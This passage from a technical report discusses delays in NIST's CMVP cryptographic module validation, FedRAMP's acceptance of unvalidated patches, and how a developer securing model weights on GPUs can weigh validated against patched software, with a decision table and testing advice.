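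The counterargument is that attackers can use a published fix to find the weakness in the old version. The tests behind the certificate missed the flaw, so passing them is no evidence that the old version is free of it. The delay is also long. An attacker who learned of a flaw when the Nitro engine joined the queue would have had over a year to use it before the CMVP finished with that module. When an attacker can reach the flaw, this argument is the stronger one.

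FedRAMP has become more willing to accept unvalidated patches. Its SC-13 guidance allows an unvalidated version that fixes a known vulnerability, and its module policy of January 2025 extends this to a validated module's "update stream", the later releases that carry its fixes. This is in tension with NIST's rule that data encrypted by an unvalidated module counts as plaintext. An agency that uses a cloud service on those terms accepts a documented risk, and the patched version remains unvalidated. The policy doesn't help with a Blackwell GPU, because there is no validated version for an update stream to start from.

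A private developer can decide case by case:

| Flaw | Version to run | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Timing leak in the OpenSSL provider's ECDSA signatures | Validated, with RSA signatures on the link | The developer can avoid the flawed function |
| Error in AES-GCM that exposes the weights or the data key | Patched, at once | Every copy of the checkpoint depends on this function |
| GPU firmware that lets the host read HBM | Patched, at once | The weights are there in plaintext, and a certificate for the transfer circuits gives no protection |
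| Fault in an algorithm that nobody uses | Validated, until the vendor updates the certificate | Patching brings little benefit |

Before deploying an urgent patch, the developer should load a test checkpoint, confirm that the tags still verify and check that the new version works with the old one. These checks take minutes and catch gross errors, though they would not have caught Debian's weak keys. If a patch affects random number generation, the developer can create the data keys in the meantime on an HSM that has its own validated generator.

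### Whether validation will get faster

The CMVP's interim validation, with its two-year certificates, was one attempt to shorten the delay. The November list has no separate stage for interim cases, and the best way for a buyer to recognise an interim certificate is by its end date. Even an instant CMVP decision would have cut the H100's 44-month delay by less than a quarter.

NIST also has a project to automate validation, in which vendors and laboratories would submit test evidence that software can check. This could help most with patched software, because a laboratory could rerun the same tests on every release. It would help less with a new GPU, because someone would still have to examine the hardware. The list of 30 November still used the ordinary stages, and it showed 71 named modules in comment resolution between laboratories and the CMVP.

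A developer ordering accelerators now should therefore plan to run them without a certificate for at least a year, and probably longer if the vendor hasn't yet named a laboratory.
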